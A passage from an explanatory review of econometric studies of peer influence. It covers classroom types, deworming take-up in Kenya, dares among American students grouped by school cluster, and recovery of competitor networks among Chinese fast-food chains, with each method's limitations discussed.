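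One possible explanation is that some teachers are better with boys and others with girls. Volpe found no sign that the parameters varied with teachers' education, experience or other recorded classroom features, but these would not measure a talent for teaching boys. The assumption about information is also doubtful here, because twenty children who spend a year in one room can see how the others are getting on. Volpe argues that they can respond only to expected results because the exam comes at the end of the year.

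### Deworming in Kenya

The second application fits the assumption better because its schools averaged more than 400 pupils. The Primary School Deworming Project, which Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer studied in 2004, ran from 1998 to 2001 in Busia, Kenya. It randomly divided 75 schools into three equal groups that began receiving free treatment in 1998, 1999 and 2001. Pupils could decline, and about 75% of the nearly 15,000 eligible pupils took the treatment in a given year.

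Girls over 13 were not eligible, so Volpe distinguished three types: girls up to 13, boys up to 13 and older boys. The model includes an unobserved effect for each school in each year, which covers infection rates and how well the school organised treatment. It also controls for pupils' earlier treatment and attendance.

As in Tennessee, pupils followed their own type more closely than other types. Volpe measures how strongly two types, taken together, prefer matching their own members to matching each other. This measure is about 28 for younger girls and younger boys, 10 for younger girls and older boys, and 12 for younger and older boys. Private incentives did not differ significantly.

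Treatment also protects untreated pupils by reducing infection, so pupils might free-ride on one another. Volpe argues that free-riding alone would make everyone respond the same way, or in proportion to how much each type spreads infection. A preference for following one's own type looks more like imitation.

The estimated sizes are again doubtful, and they are imprecise. For younger pupils, the difference between girls' influence on girls and their influence on boys is 12.3, with a standard error of 5.0. Only 25 schools offered treatment in 1998 and 50 in 1999, far fewer than the 250 groups in Volpe's smallest general simulation. However, further simulations with the actual number and size of schools supported the method.

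Absence on the day of treatment was an important reason for missing it. If a local event kept many of the younger girls in one school at home that day, they would appear to have copied one another. Neither controls for earlier attendance nor a school effect that is the same for everyone would remove this apparent influence.

### Letting the data group the schools

Volpe compares observable types, while Lin and colleagues look for differences between schools, whether or not any recorded characteristic explains them. In their data on 9,262 American students in 119 schools, 41% of students said they had done something dangerous in the past year because someone dared them to. Lin and colleagues give each school its own intercept and can still measure peer influence because students in the same school have different friends.

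The method first estimates the model separately for each school. It then groups schools with similar coefficients into clusters, choosing the number of clusters by weighing fit against complexity, and estimates the model again within each cluster. Lin and colleagues correct the bias from estimating so many intercepts by generating artificial data from the estimated model, re-estimating the model on such data many times, and subtracting the typical error.

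When all schools are pooled, the coefficient on friends' expected behaviour is 0.303, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.083 to 0.515. In one of the two clusters it is −0.225, which is not significantly different from zero, and in the other it is 0.688, with an interval from 0.406 to 0.943. If a student has a 40% chance of accepting a dare when no friends do, the chance when all friends do would be 47% under the pooled estimate and 57% under the second cluster's estimate.

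The clusters may not be defined by peer influence, because the method groups schools by all their coefficients at once. In the first cluster, students in the highest intelligence category were less likely to take dares than those in the lowest, but in the second they were more likely to. In simulations about the same size as the real data, the method put 99.7% of schools in the correct cluster, but the simulated clusters were much further apart than the estimated ones.

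The model also leaves out contextual effects, though Lin and colleagues describe adding them as a straightforward extension. Part of the 0.688 could therefore reflect what students' friends are like rather than what those friends are expected to do. School intercepts cannot correct for this, or for the tendency of students who enjoy taking risks to become friends.

### Recovering the network from repeated choices

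All these studies begin with a known class, school or list of friends. *Discrete Choice with Endogenous Peer Selection* (Kashaev and Lazzati, 2026) shows how to recover the network itself from a long record of everyone's choices. In their model, people revise their choices one at a time, as in Blume's revision process. If Ann's probability of choosing an action changes with Ben's current choice while everyone else's stays the same, Ben belongs to Ann's reference group. The order of events avoids the reflection problem, because Ben's choice is already fixed when Ann decides.

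People in the model may also overlook some of their peers, noticing only a random subset each time they reconsider. They may be more likely to notice those who made the same choice as they did. Such inattention makes influence harder to measure. If Ben's choosing an action raises Ann's probability of choosing it from 50% to 60%, she may always notice him and respond slightly, or she may notice him a quarter of the time and then choose the action with probability 90%. Kashaev and Lazzati separate attention from influence by comparing similar people who have different numbers of potential peers, or by assuming that peers do not affect the appeal of doing nothing.

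The model was applied to five large fast-food chains deciding whether to open or close restaurants in different Chinese markets. Attention to competitors varied considerably across chains and markets, and limited attention led firms to expand too much.

Shared circumstances remain a problem even with a long record. If a new shopping district leads one chain to open a restaurant and another to follow a few months later, the second may be responding to the district rather than to its rival. Unless the data include such changes in local demand, the method could show a link between two firms that ignore each other.
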